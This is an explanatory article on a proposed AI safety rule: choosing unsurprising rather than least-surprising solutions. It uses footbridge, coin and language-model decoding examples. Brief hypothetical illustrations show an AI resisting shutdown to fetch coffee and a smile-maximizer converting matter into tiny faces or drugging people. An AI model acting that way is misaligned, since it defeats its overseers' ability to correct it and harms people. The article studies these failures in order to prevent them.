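# Choosing unsurprising rather than least surprising solutions in AI search

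## The rule and where it comes from

Choosing unsurprising rather than least surprising solutions is a proposed safety rule for AI systems that search for plans or designs. An AI that follows it avoids bizarre solutions by preferring ones it would have considered fairly likely in advance, but it does not seek out the single most likely one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, described the rule in 2022 in a few lines of a serial story. The rule draws on older proposals for keeping an AI close to familiar ways of doing things, and on information theory's exact measure of surprise.

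### Measuring surprise

Suppose a town council asks an AI to design a footbridge over a stream. The AI searches by generating candidate designs, comparing them and returning one. It can also estimate, separately from each design's quality, how likely a request of this kind is to end in that design. Say it considers four designs and gives them the probabilities in the table below. These probabilities form the base distribution, the probability distribution over possible solutions that the AI uses to measure surprise.

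The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

| Design | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber beam | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steel beam | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Stone arch | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Rope suspension | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |

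The last column adds up to 1.75 bits. This is the entropy of the distribution, or the average surprisal of a design that the AI draws at random according to these probabilities. The steel beam, at 2 bits, is closest to this average. The timber beam is the mode, or most probable outcome, and therefore the least surprising. Its surprisal is 0.75 bits below the entropy.

A fifth candidate might be a living bridge, grown across the stream from the roots of a genetically engineered willow. If we give it a probability of one in a million and lower the others slightly to make room, its surprisal is just under 20 bits. A rule against surprising solutions excludes the willow, which is most of what anyone would want from such a rule. Oddly, in Yudkowsky's version the AI also shouldn't insist on timber merely because timber is most likely.

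Which design counts as the mode, and so as the least surprising, depends partly on how the AI lists the options. In the four-design example, the mode is timber, which comes up in half of all random draws and isn't a weird choice. But the space of real designs is vastly larger, and the AI might list fifty varieties of timber bridge separately, at a probability of 1/100 each. Each variety would then have a surprisal of about 6.6 bits, and the steel beam would become the least surprising design, even though a timber bridge of some sort would still be twice as likely as a steel one.

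A design with low surprisal is likely under the base distribution, but it can still be bad. The base distribution doesn't measure whether a bridge will stand up, so the AI needs a separate judgement of quality. The rule about surprise limits how the AI may act on that judgement.

### The entry on conservatism

A review describes Yudkowsky's story *Project Lawful*, also known as *Planecrash*, as a series of forum posts that he wrote under the pen name "Iarwain" with a co-author, "lintamande". One character comes from dath ilan, an invented civilisation that has decided against building a powerful AI but has worked out the theory in case it ever has to build one quickly. The rule appears in that civilisation's list of design principles. In April 2023 Christopher King copied the list to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, under the title *Corrigibility at some small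 length by dath ilan*.

Although the list appears in a work of fiction, Yudkowsky meant it seriously. In June 2022, before finishing it, he challenged other researchers to write a better one in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (Yudkowsky, 2022). He described the principles as being for a "Bounded Thing" that carries out a single task, or class of tasks, without destroying the world. He said he was writing his own version in an afternoon, and he claimed to have invented nearly every principle of this kind himself, except myopia (keeping the AI's attention on short-term effects) and quantilisation, a method of partly random selection that he credited to Jessica Taylor. He had thought about the problem for a long time, but he gave no proof or experiment to support the rule.

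Corrigibility, the subject of the list, is the property of accepting correction. LessWrong's reference page *Corrigibility* defines a corrigible agent as one that does not interfere with what people would intuitively see as attempts to correct it, or to correct their own mistakes in building it. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist correction. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), which traces the proposal to 2014, gives the example of an AI that fetches coffee. The AI cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whatever its makers think.

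Yudkowsky's list describes a limited machine with many separate restraints, rather than one with a deep understanding of why it should accept correction. Each restraint should make a disaster less likely if the others fail. The machine gets one task, bounded in space, time, and the knowledge and effort it requires. It looks for adequate solutions and stops when it has one. It has off-switches and builds others into its plans.

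Conservatism is one of these restraints. In the entry's opening example, a machine that can solve its problem with an ordinary banana should use one, rather than a genetically engineered superbanana made for the purpose. Yudkowsky then extends the principle to every subtask of the machine's thinking, so that in any search for a solution it should "choose an unsurprising one relative to your probability distribution".

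Extending the rule to subtasks makes it demanding. A machine that designs a bridge also has to find a way to estimate loads, an order in which to run its tests and a format for storing the results, and each of these is a small search. If the rule applied only to the finished design, a very strange process could still produce an ordinary-looking bridge, and the danger might lie in the strange part. Applying the rule at every level covers the process too, but it requires a sensible base distribution for every kind of subtask, including kinds that nobody listed in advance.

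Yudkowsky adds in parentheses that the machine should not pick the least surprising solution, because "anything at a weird extreme of low surprisingness may be weird in other ways". He gives no example, but the entry on mild optimisation, earlier in the same list, describes a mechanism. A hard search for the best solution ends at an extreme of the space of solutions. Pushing one quality to its extreme also pushes correlated qualities, and extreme conditions tend to break things. A machine that minimises surprisal is also searching hard for an extreme, so the same mechanism applies.

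Yudkowsky's other reason is that a weird task should have a solution that is at least a little weird. According to another entry in the list, operators who could do the job themselves would not need the machine. The tasks that would justify building it are therefore likely to be unusual, and the most ordinary response in the base distribution may not work for them.

The last and most speculative entry on the list brings up surprise again. It imagines a machine with a general grasp of corrigibility, which might notice that it was behaving in surprising ways while trying to be unsurprising. Nobody in the story thinks it wise to attempt that design in a hurry, and the simpler machine they would build would lack that understanding.

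Yudkowsky does not say in the entry how low a surprisal counts as unsurprising, or which probability distribution he means. "Your" distribution could describe the solutions that people have used for similar tasks, or the solutions that the AI's own search tends to produce. These might agree for a footbridge, but for a task that no human has ever done, there is no record of human solutions, so the AI can only measure surprise against what its own search tends to produce.

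Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to the whole exercise in a reply to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. To him, a list of principles seemed like the wrong level of abstraction for building a corrigible system or thinking about one. He wanted to hear which features of how people produce a system, or how it operates, lead it to be corrigible. His objection is especially strong against the conservatism entry, which describes a good choice but doesn't specify a procedure for making one.

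### Conservative concepts

Arbital, an online encyclopaedia to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, had published a fuller treatment of conservatism years earlier. It was up by March 2016, when Christiano (2016) commented on it in *It seems critical to distinguish*. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* begins with learning rather than planning. An AI sees some examples that fit a concept and some that do not, and has to decide where the concept's boundary lies.

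The page illustrates this with an example in which someone has a category of numbers in mind and, when asked, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several categories fit those answers equally well.

| Category | Numbers it admits | Character |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many | simple, not conservative |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | simple and conservative |
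| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | slightly less simple, more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | conservative, not simple |

A learner that looks only for the simplest category chooses the odd numbers, and then accepts −1 or 9⁹⁹⁹ as good instances. A conservative learner looks for a category that is simple and also admits as little as possible. It needs both criteria, because without simplicity it could just list the examples it has already seen, which is useless for making anything new.

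A broad category becomes dangerous when an AI starts to produce instances of it as well as recognise them. Arbital describes a very early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. An AI that learned the simplest concept separating smiles from non-smiles, and then tried to make as many smiles as it could, might convert all the matter in reach into microscopic smiley faces, because it could make far more of them from the available material. These would satisfy the learned concept but lack everything else that the training examples had in common.

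The burrito problem, a more modest version of the same difficulty, is to get an AI to make something that is actually a burrito and is safe to eat. Suppose the trainers show it five burritos and five things that are not burritos. The simplest rule that separates the two groups will not include a condition about poison unless one of the negative examples was poisoned. If the trainers include a burrito laced with botulinum toxin, the AI may still not learn to avoid ricin, and if they cover ricin too, it may still not learn to avoid radioactive iodine. They cannot list every way a burrito can go wrong. A conservative concept relies instead on the positive examples, which happen not to be poisonous in any of these ways, and restricts the AI to burritos similar to them. It must still allow a sixth burrito whose molecules are not arranged exactly like those of the first five.

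The boundary must also be drawn around actual burritos rather than pictures of them. A poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical to a camera, so the AI must apply the concept to its model of what caused the image.

Readers of the page suspected that this was an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty on false positives. One of them wrote it as a quantity to minimise:

100(1 − λ) × false-positive rate + (1 − λ) × false-negative rate + λ × complexity

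Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much simplicity counts, and wrongly accepting something is penalized a hundred times as heavily as wrongly rejecting it. An earlier reply in the same discussion had already pointed out the difficulty that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, in which case the AI lacks the information to work out what its trainers meant. A penalty on false positives applies only to mistakes that show up in the labelled data, so if the examples include no poisoned burrito, accepting one adds no penalty, however large the multiplier.

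### Conservative plans

An AI can make a genuine burrito by alarming means, so Arbital extends the idea to plans. Other things being equal, a conservative planner buys ingredients from a shop and cooks them rather than building nanomachinery to assemble the burrito. In a second example, the AI watches human players run around inside a video game and then has to get a box to the far end of a room. It could make the box-mover fly, but it keeps it on the ground because the players stayed on the ground.

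The rule is meant as a backup in case another safeguard fails. Suppose an AI's task is to paint cars pink, and its measure of side effects has a loophole that lets it turn everything in reach into pink cars. Some step of that plan, such as taking stars apart for material, would be very different from any normal way of painting cars, so a conservative planner would not take it automatically.

Sometimes the unusual step is better. The nanomachine, for example, might produce the burrito with fewer side effects than any shopping trip. For such cases, Arbital proposes that the AI flag the step as non-conservative and show it to the user before going ahead. A planner might thus avoid unusual steps as far as possible, or plan freely and report any unusual steps. The second approach sacrifices less capability but depends on the user's judgement. As with human checking in general, the user may not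 understand what they are approving.

A solution can use familiar means and still be bad. In the Arbital page's example, the conservative version of the smile-maker produces smiles on real human heads using existing drugs such as heroin. That is closer to what anyone intended than molecular faces, but it is still a catastrophe. The page presents conservatism as one component among several and does not claim that it would solve the problem of giving an AI the right goals.

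The step from these proposals to the rule of 2022 is short but it changes two things. Arbital compares a plan with the usual way of doing something, or with plans that people have already approved. Yudkowsky's later rule uses the AI's own probabilities instead, which yields a number for any candidate at all and needs no stock of approved examples, but also gives up the human approval that those examples carried. The other change is the limit at the bottom. An early entry on conservative strategies, which survives in *Corrigibility*, tells the AI to do something "as similar as possible" to outcomes and strategies on an approved list. That is an instruction to go to the extreme, and by 2022 Yudkowsky was warning against exactly that. (Christiano and Yudkowsky had meanwhile argued on Arbital over whether to aim for the thing most likely to be a burrito or the most burrito-like thing.)

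### What has to be true for the rule to work

In his parenthesis, Yudkowsky assumes that the least surprising solution is noticeably different from typical draws from the base distribution. This does not hold in the footbridge example, where half of all draws are timber beams. Mathematics, and experiments on systems that can report their own probabilities, could help determine whether it holds in the enormous spaces where real searches take place.

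Even if the mode is atypical, it isn't necessarily dangerous. A bridge whose planks all had exactly the average width would be rare, but that wouldn't make it unsafe. Yudkowsky says only that an extreme "may" be weird in other ways. Supporting this claim requires cases in which a real system's most probable output is worse than a merely probable one, and some idea of why. Without them, we could drop the warning about the extreme and keep the advice to avoid surprising solutions.

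The rule also needs a procedure for choosing among unsurprising solutions, because a search has to return one of them and the way it chooses can undo the benefit. Arbital raises this problem with its own proposal. Under enough optimisation pressure, an AI that looks for the highest-scoring item among everything conservative may select one of the few dangerous items that the boundary let through. Arbital suggests fixing this by defining conservatism so that a candidate counts as exceptional if it is the only conservative one with some special property the search was after. But every plan an AI chooses is special in at least one respect, namely that the AI chose it, and Arbital does not resolve this problem.

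## Why the most probable outcome is not a typical one

The least surprising solution can be further from a typical one than the example of four footbridges can show. A real design has many parts, and a design that uses the most likely option for every part is very unlike an ordinary one. A biased coin is the simplest way to see why.

### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times, writing down the results in order. Heads is more likely on every toss, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, though few people would expect to see it.

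The surprisal of a head is −log₂ 0.7, or about 0.515 bits, and the surprisal of a tail is −log₂ 0.3, or about 1.737 bits. The probabilities of independent tosses multiply, so their surprisals add. A run of 100 heads has a surprisal of 51.5 bits. The average surprisal is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits per toss, or 88.1 bits for 100 tosses, which is the entropy of the experiment.

The spread around that average shows how unusual 51.5 bits is. Changing one head to a tail adds 1.222 bits of surprisal. The number of heads has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, so the surprisal has a standard deviation of about 5.6 bits. The mode's surprisal is 36.7 bits, or about 6.5 standard deviations, below the average.

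| Heads | Surprisal of one such sequence (bits) | Number of such sequences | Probability of this many heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.5 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 90 | 63.7 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.000001 |
| 80 | 75.9 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.008 |
| 70 | 88.1 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.087 |
| 60 | 100.4 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 0.008 |
| 50 | 112.6 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.00001 |

When a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is flipped 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads. Any particular sequence with 70 heads is about 110 billion times less probable. But so many sequences have 70 heads that one of them turns up in almost 9% of runs, while the all-heads sequence turns up about once in three million billion runs. Sequences with 60 to 80 heads make up less than 3% of all possible sequences but have about 98% of the probability.

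The effect is already strong in short sequences. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) uses the same coin with 20 tosses. The probability of all heads is about 0.08%, while the probability of 13, 14 or 15 heads is more than 53%.

*The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of MacKay's (2003) textbook on information theory, gives an example using random strings of 100 symbols, each of which is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The average surprisal of a string is 46.9 bits. Fifteen randomly drawn strings range from 37.3 to 65.9 bits, while the most probable string, which is all zeros, has only 15.2.

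### Equipartition and the typical set

Claude Shannon proved in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, that long random messages behave this way in general. If a message is long enough, its surprisal per symbol is almost certain to be very close to the entropy per symbol. Information theorists call this the asymptotic equipartition property, "asymptotic" because it holds more exactly as messages get longer and "equipartition" because the typical messages divide the probability almost equally. Cover and Thomas, who wrote a standard textbook, summarize it as "Almost all events are almost equally surprising" (quoted in the course notes *ECE 515 Information Theory*).

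For independent tosses, the proof takes only a few steps. If sᵢ is the surprisal of toss number i, the surprisal of a sequence of n tosses is

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

Each of these terms is a random number. For the 70% coin, it is 0.515 with probability 0.7 and 1.737 with probability 0.3. Its mean is H, the entropy of a single toss. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent copies of a random number gets close to its mean, so the total surprisal divided by n gets close to H.

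Chebyshev's inequality, which MacKay uses in his proof, bounds how slowly the average surprisal per toss approaches H. The chance that the average misses H by β or more is at most σ²/(nβ²), where σ² is the variance of one toss's surprisal. For this coin σ² is about 0.314, so after 10,000 tosses the chance of missing by at least 0.1 bits per toss is at most about 0.3%. The all-heads sequence misses H by 0.367 bits per toss, however long it is.

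Shannon used the phrase "typical sequence" only informally, according to *The Method of Types*, and the formal definitions came later. In the usual one, we choose a small margin ε. The typical set then contains every sequence of length n that satisfies

n(H − ε) ≤ surprisal ≤ n(H + ε)

For any margin, a long enough sequence is almost certain to fall in this set. The set has at most 2 to the power n(H + ε) members, because each has a probability of at least 2 to the power −n(H + ε) and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Shannon wrote that for most purposes we can treat the source as if it produced just 2 to the power nH sequences, all equally probable.

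MacKay warns against taking literally the claim that members of the typical set are about equally probable. A sequence with 80 heads is about 23 million times as probable as one with 60, although both fall within the range of head counts that has 98% of the probability. Members of the typical set are close only in surprisal per toss.

An AI that follows a rule about surprise therefore can't use a fixed number of bits as its limit. The living willow bridge was outlandish at just under 20 bits because the average footbridge had about 1.75, while an ordinary run of 100 tosses has 88 bits. The AI needs to compare a solution's surprisal with the entropy, and the surprisal can be too far above or below it. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024), which applies equipartition to text from language models, calls strings with too much surprisal "under-typical" and strings with too little "over-typical".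 It includes a proof that over-typical strings are a vanishing fraction of all grammatical strings as length increases. So an AI that draws solutions at random will hardly ever find an over-typical one, but it will find one if it searches for low surprisal, which is what Yudkowsky tells it not to do in his parenthesis.

But a solution can have the right surprisal and still be unusual. A run of 70 heads followed by 30 tails has the average surprisal of 88.1 bits, so it belongs to the typical set however narrow the margin. Anyone who saw it would still suspect a trick, because nearly all sequences with 70 heads are jumbled and random tossing almost never produces one this orderly. But an AI that searched the typical set for a sequence with some special property, such as tidiness, could easily return it. The typical set therefore describes random draws well but gives much weaker protection against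 an AI that searches within it.

### A thousand measurements

The same thing happens with quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a design has 1,000 measurements, and each varies independently around its usual value along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This is a Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, and its mode is the design in which every measurement has exactly its usual value.

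A design's distance from this central one is the square root of the sum of its squared deviations. Each of the 1,000 squared deviations averages 1, so their sum is about 1,000 and the distance is about 31.6. Because of the law of large numbers, the distance varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The mode, at distance zero, is therefore about 45 standard deviations from a typical draw.

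The probability density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a distance of 31.6. (Density is probability per unit of volume, since any exact point has a probability of zero.) But there is very little volume near the centre. A thin shell at distance r has a volume proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, so doubling the distance multiplies the volume by 2⁹⁹⁹. The density is proportional to e^(−r²/2). The probability of landing in the shell is its volume times the density, which is greatest when r is √999, or about 31.6.

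A typical draw can be far from the centre without being extreme in any one coordinate. *Bayesian inference* (2024) describes a simulation of 100,000 draws in 30 dimensions, where the usual distance from the centre is about 5.5. No coordinate in any of the draws came near that value. The distance comes from many modest deviations, and the mode is unusual because it has none.

### The average airman

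Human bodies show a similar pattern. In *The "Average Man"?*, Gilbert Daniels (1952) looked for a man of average build among 4,063 flying personnel whom the United States Air Force had measured in 1950. He chose ten measurements useful for designing clothes. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which usually took in the middle 25 to 30% of the group. Then he went through the measurements one at a time and removed everyone who fell outside the range.

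Daniels also reported how many of the full group were average on each measurement separately. The last column shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated, calculated by multiplying those proportions.

| Measurement | Men remaining | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
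| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Body measurements are correlated. Tall men tend to have long arms, so a man who is average on one measurement is more likely to be average on the next. The middle column therefore falls more slowly than the last one, but it still reaches zero after ten steps. The parts of a real design are correlated too, so the mode becomes atypical more slowly than in the coin and Gaussian examples, but Daniels's figures suggest that moderate correlation only delays the effect.

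Daniels then took one of the two men left after the ninth step and checked 100 of the man's measurements. Only 62 of them fell in the middle 40% of the population. Daniels concluded that the average man was a misleading basis for design, and that engineers should work from the range of each measurement instead.

If the ten measurements follow bell curves, the average build is still the most likely single build, because a narrow band around the average on all ten contains more men than a band of the same size anywhere else. It is atypical only in lacking the deviations that nearly everyone has on some measurement, and a man with that build would be no worse for it.

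The same goes for the coin. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on language models, calls the coin's odd mode "a benign curiosity" because tossing a coin involves no task and no standard of quality.

### Which solution is the least surprising?

So far each example has had a definite mode. But when a solution involves continuous quantities, the mode depends on which quantities the AI uses to describe it.

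Suppose the AI has to choose the size of a square stone footing for the bridge, with sides of up to one metre. Let x be the length of a side in metres, with probability density 6x(1 − x). The density is highest at x = 0.5, so the least surprising footing has sides of 50 centimetres.

Now suppose the AI describes the same footings by their area, a = x². For every range of footings to keep its probability, the density must become 3(1 − √a). This is highest at a = 0, so the least surprising footing is now one with no area, which cannot exist.

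The AI's beliefs haven't changed, and the chance of a footing with sides between 40 and 60 centimetres is 29.6% either way. But footings with sides under 10 centimetres all have areas under a hundredth of a square metre, so their small probability is concentrated in a narrow range of areas.

Using the typical set instead of the mode doesn't remove the difficulty. A contributor to *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, explains that the entropy of a density also changes with the coordinates, so a typical set that relies on entropy does not carry over cleanly from one set of coordinates to another. The probability of a whole range, however, stays the same when the coordinates change. A rule based on such probabilities, such as excluding footings in the most extreme 1% of sizes, therefore gives the same answer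 whether size is measured by side length or by area.

Solutions that are separate, countable options don't have this problem with coordinates, but their surprisal still depends on how finely the AI describes them. In the footbridge example, splitting timber into fifty varieties made steel the mode. With the coin, a coarser description makes the mode typical. If we record only the number of heads and ignore their order, the most probable result is 70 heads, which has a surprisal of about 3.5 bits, close to the entropy of about 4.2. The all-heads sequence seems strange because people naturally group sequences by their number of heads, but *Making the Most of your Model* points out that the distribution over sequences gives a weight to each one.

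A detailed description can also make a dull solution look surprising. The timber beam has a surprisal of 1 bit. Suppose the AI's description also records which way up each of twenty identical bolts lies, with both ways equally likely. Each bolt adds 1 bit, so the beam's surprisal rises to 21 bits, which is more than the living willow had without that detail. An AI that compared the two numbers would reject the beam as the more bizarre design.

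The AI could avoid this by describing every candidate in equal detail and leaving out irrelevant details. But deciding which details matter requires a judgement about the task, which the AI can't get from the probabilities. For example, a bolt's orientation doesn't matter to a pedestrian but might matter a lot to whoever has to tighten it.

### Where the most probable outcome is typical

In a small space, the mode is often ordinary. For a single toss of the 70% coin, the mode is heads, which comes up 70% of the time. For n tosses, the mode's surprisal is about 0.65 × √n standard deviations below the average, which is about 2 standard deviations for ten tosses and about 6.5 for a hundred. This distance increases because the gap between the mode's surprisal and the average grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n.

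The mode is also typical when it has most of the probability, even if the space is large. If a coin lands heads 99.9% of the time, about 90% of 100-toss runs are all heads, and all-heads runs become rare only when they are thousands of tosses long. A fair coin is an exception for a different reason. Each of its 100-toss sequences has a surprisal of exactly 100 bits, so every sequence is both typical and tied for most probable.

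Many tasks are like the 99.9% coin. A competent AI multiplying 7 by 8 puts nearly all its probability on 56, and a rule that forbade the least surprising answer would make it give a wrong one. Yudkowsky's entry on mild optimisation in *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* forbids the machine to look for the best solution to a problem, except in small formal spaces that the machine's builders know about when they build it. The conservatism entry in the same list needs a similar exception but doesn't have one.

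Most plans that an AI might actually make fall between these cases and long runs of coin tosses, and the theorem covers them only loosely. It also applies to sources that are stationary and ergodic, which *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) explicitly assumes of language. Roughly, this means that the source's statistics don't change over time and that its averages can be estimated from one long sample. A construction plan may not meet these conditions, because it has a beginning and an end, and an early choice can settle many of the later ones. If choosing timber fixes the joints, the tools and the suppliers, then a plan with a hundred entries may contain only a few real choices, and the most probable plan may be quite typical.

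However, small choices should not each be exempted separately. Yudkowsky wants the rule to apply to each subtask, and a plan with a hundred independent subtasks is a large space even if each subtask has only four options. Suppose a council orders a hundred footbridges, and the AI picks each one using the four probabilities from the earlier example. If it takes the least surprising option every time, it builds a hundred timber beams. That plan has a surprisal of 100 bits, which is 9 standard deviations below the average of 175 (one standard deviation is about 8.3 bits). Although no single choice was odd, the same fungus could rot all hundred bridges.

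## What happens when language models write their most probable text

Researchers can use language models to directly test the warning about the least surprising solution. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so researchers can look for its most probable text and have people judge it. In experiments from 2019 onwards, that text was often empty or repeated a phrase over and over. But later work traced many of these failures to a few kinds of bad text, and some researchers found that moving towards more probable text improved a model's reasoning.

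### How a model gives a text its probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including a special token that ends the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The surprisal of the text is therefore the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, as it was for coin tosses, except that the probabilities change after every token.

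Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The bridge is". It gives "very" a probability of 0.56 and "closed" a probability of 0.44. After "closed" it always stops. After "very" it writes "old" or "narrow" with equal probability, and then stops.

| Completion | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| very old | 0.28 | 1.84 |
| very narrow | 0.28 | 1.84 |

The mode is "closed", even though "very" is the more likely first word. A real model has too many possible texts for anyone to find the mode by listing them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more texts of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*).

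A decoding method is a procedure for choosing a text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. In the example, it writes "very" and produces a completion of probability 0.28, so it misses the mode. Beam search keeps several partial texts. At each step it extends each of them with every possible token and keeps only the most probable results. The number it keeps is the beam size. A beam size of two is enough to find "closed" in the example, but in a realistic space even a large beam may miss the mode.

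Other methods draw tokens at random. Pure sampling uses the model's own probabilities, so each text appears with the probability the model assigns to it. Temperature sampling raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and as the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding. Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling (also called top-p) keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

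### Empty translations

Translation systems usually relied on beam search, on the assumption that more probable translations would be better. But larger beams eventually made translations worse. In an example from the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), quality peaked at a beam size of 10, and translations became too short with larger beams.

Stahlberg and Byrne wanted to know what a perfect search would find. They started with the translation found by beam search, then explored every partial translation that could still lead to a more probable one. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so the search could abandon a partial translation once it was less probable than a complete one already found. This method was guaranteed to find the mode, but it was too slow for practical use.

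They translated 2,169 sentences of news from English into German. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search did well only because it failed to find these empty translations. The problem was worst for long sentences and affected almost every sentence over 40 tokens. With a larger, highly tuned model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

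This can happen because a text's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million chance to stopping immediately, which is a surprisal of about 20 bits. A good translation of 30 tokens might average 1 bit per token, since there are several reasonable ways to phrase each part, for a total of 30 bits. The empty translation is then about a thousand times as probable as that particular good one, even if good translations together have nearly all the probability.

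Stahlberg and Byrne thought the cause was a bias towards short translations in the model itself. Even when they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable ones were still too short, at 0.3 to 0.5 times its length.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the search for the most probable translation instead. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, then sampled 1,000 translations of every sentence directly from the model's distribution. On text similar to the training data, between 7.2% and 29.1% of sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples, depending on the languages. Those sentences had an average of only about 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples. The samples also matched human translations more closely than beam search output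 did in length and, in most cases, in word statistics.

From this they concluded that the mode has so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary". But low probability can't be the whole objection, because no other single translation is more probable than the mode. *Making the Most of your Model* accepts that the mode is rare and examines what makes it bad.

Being typical doesn't make a random draw a good translation either. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, single samples averaged 25.9 on familiar text and 22.4 on unfamiliar text, while beam search scored 29.4 and 28.6.

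Eikema and Aziz got better results with minimum Bayes risk decoding. Their version draws 30 samples and returns the one with the highest average similarity to the whole set. An empty translation does badly because it resembles none of the others. The method scored 30.2 on familiar text and 28.8 on unfamiliar text, though beam search was still clearly better at translating unfamiliar text between English and German.

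An AI could choose among unsurprising solutions in one way by drawing a handful and taking the one most like the rest. But it would need a measure of similarity, which the probabilities don't provide. Overlapping words are a reasonable measure for translations, but it is less obvious what makes two bridge designs similar.

### Repetition

A model continuing a story or an article has much more freedom than one translating a source sentence. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied such continuations with GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model from OpenAI. For each decoding method, they generated 5,000 continuations of web pages, each up to 200 tokens long. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

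They reported each method's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token in bits. The table gives the average surprisal, calculated from the perplexity.

| Text | Average surprisal per token (bits) | Ends in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, size 16 | 0.57 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 0.58 | 73.66% |
| Human writing | 3.63 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.36% |
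| Pure sampling | 4.51 | 0.22% |

Text from greedy decoding and beam search had less than a sixth of the surprisal of human writing. One continuation of a news story about unicorns ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. Larger beam sizes reduced repetition, but mainly because they produced shorter texts. For the unicorn story, beam sizes of 64 or more produced no text at all.

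Each time a phrase recurs, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again, so continuing the loop soon adds almost no surprisal. Holtzman and colleagues also suspected a deeper reason, which is that people avoid stating the obvious. If so, always choosing the most predictable word can't produce good writing, even with a better model.

Pure sampling avoided loops, but its text often became incoherent. At each step, the model gives too much total probability to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Over 200 tokens, pure sampling will probably draw a few of them, and each one can make the text after it incoherent. Nucleus sampling removes these tokens, and its text came closest to human writing in average surprisal. These results give some support to both halves of Yudkowsky's advice, since text was worse when it was much more or much less surprising than human writing.

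But pure sampling also shows the risk of relying on the typical set. In a long text, nearly everything that pure sampling produces is typical of the model's distribution, including the incoherent parts. An AI that chose typical solutions would reproduce its own errors at their usual rate.

### Ratings that rise and then fall

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied text between these extremes. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations, with a wide range of probabilities, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Every continuation had 30 tokens, so length could not explain differences in the ratings.

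Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of −58.09, then fell. If the logarithms are natural, the peak is at about 84 bits, or 2.8 bits per token. The least probable continuations were nonsense, and the most probable tended to repeat the prompt. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. The curve is based on only 100 texts, which were hard to rate. When five people compared the same pairs of texts in a follow-up, their agreement was only about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

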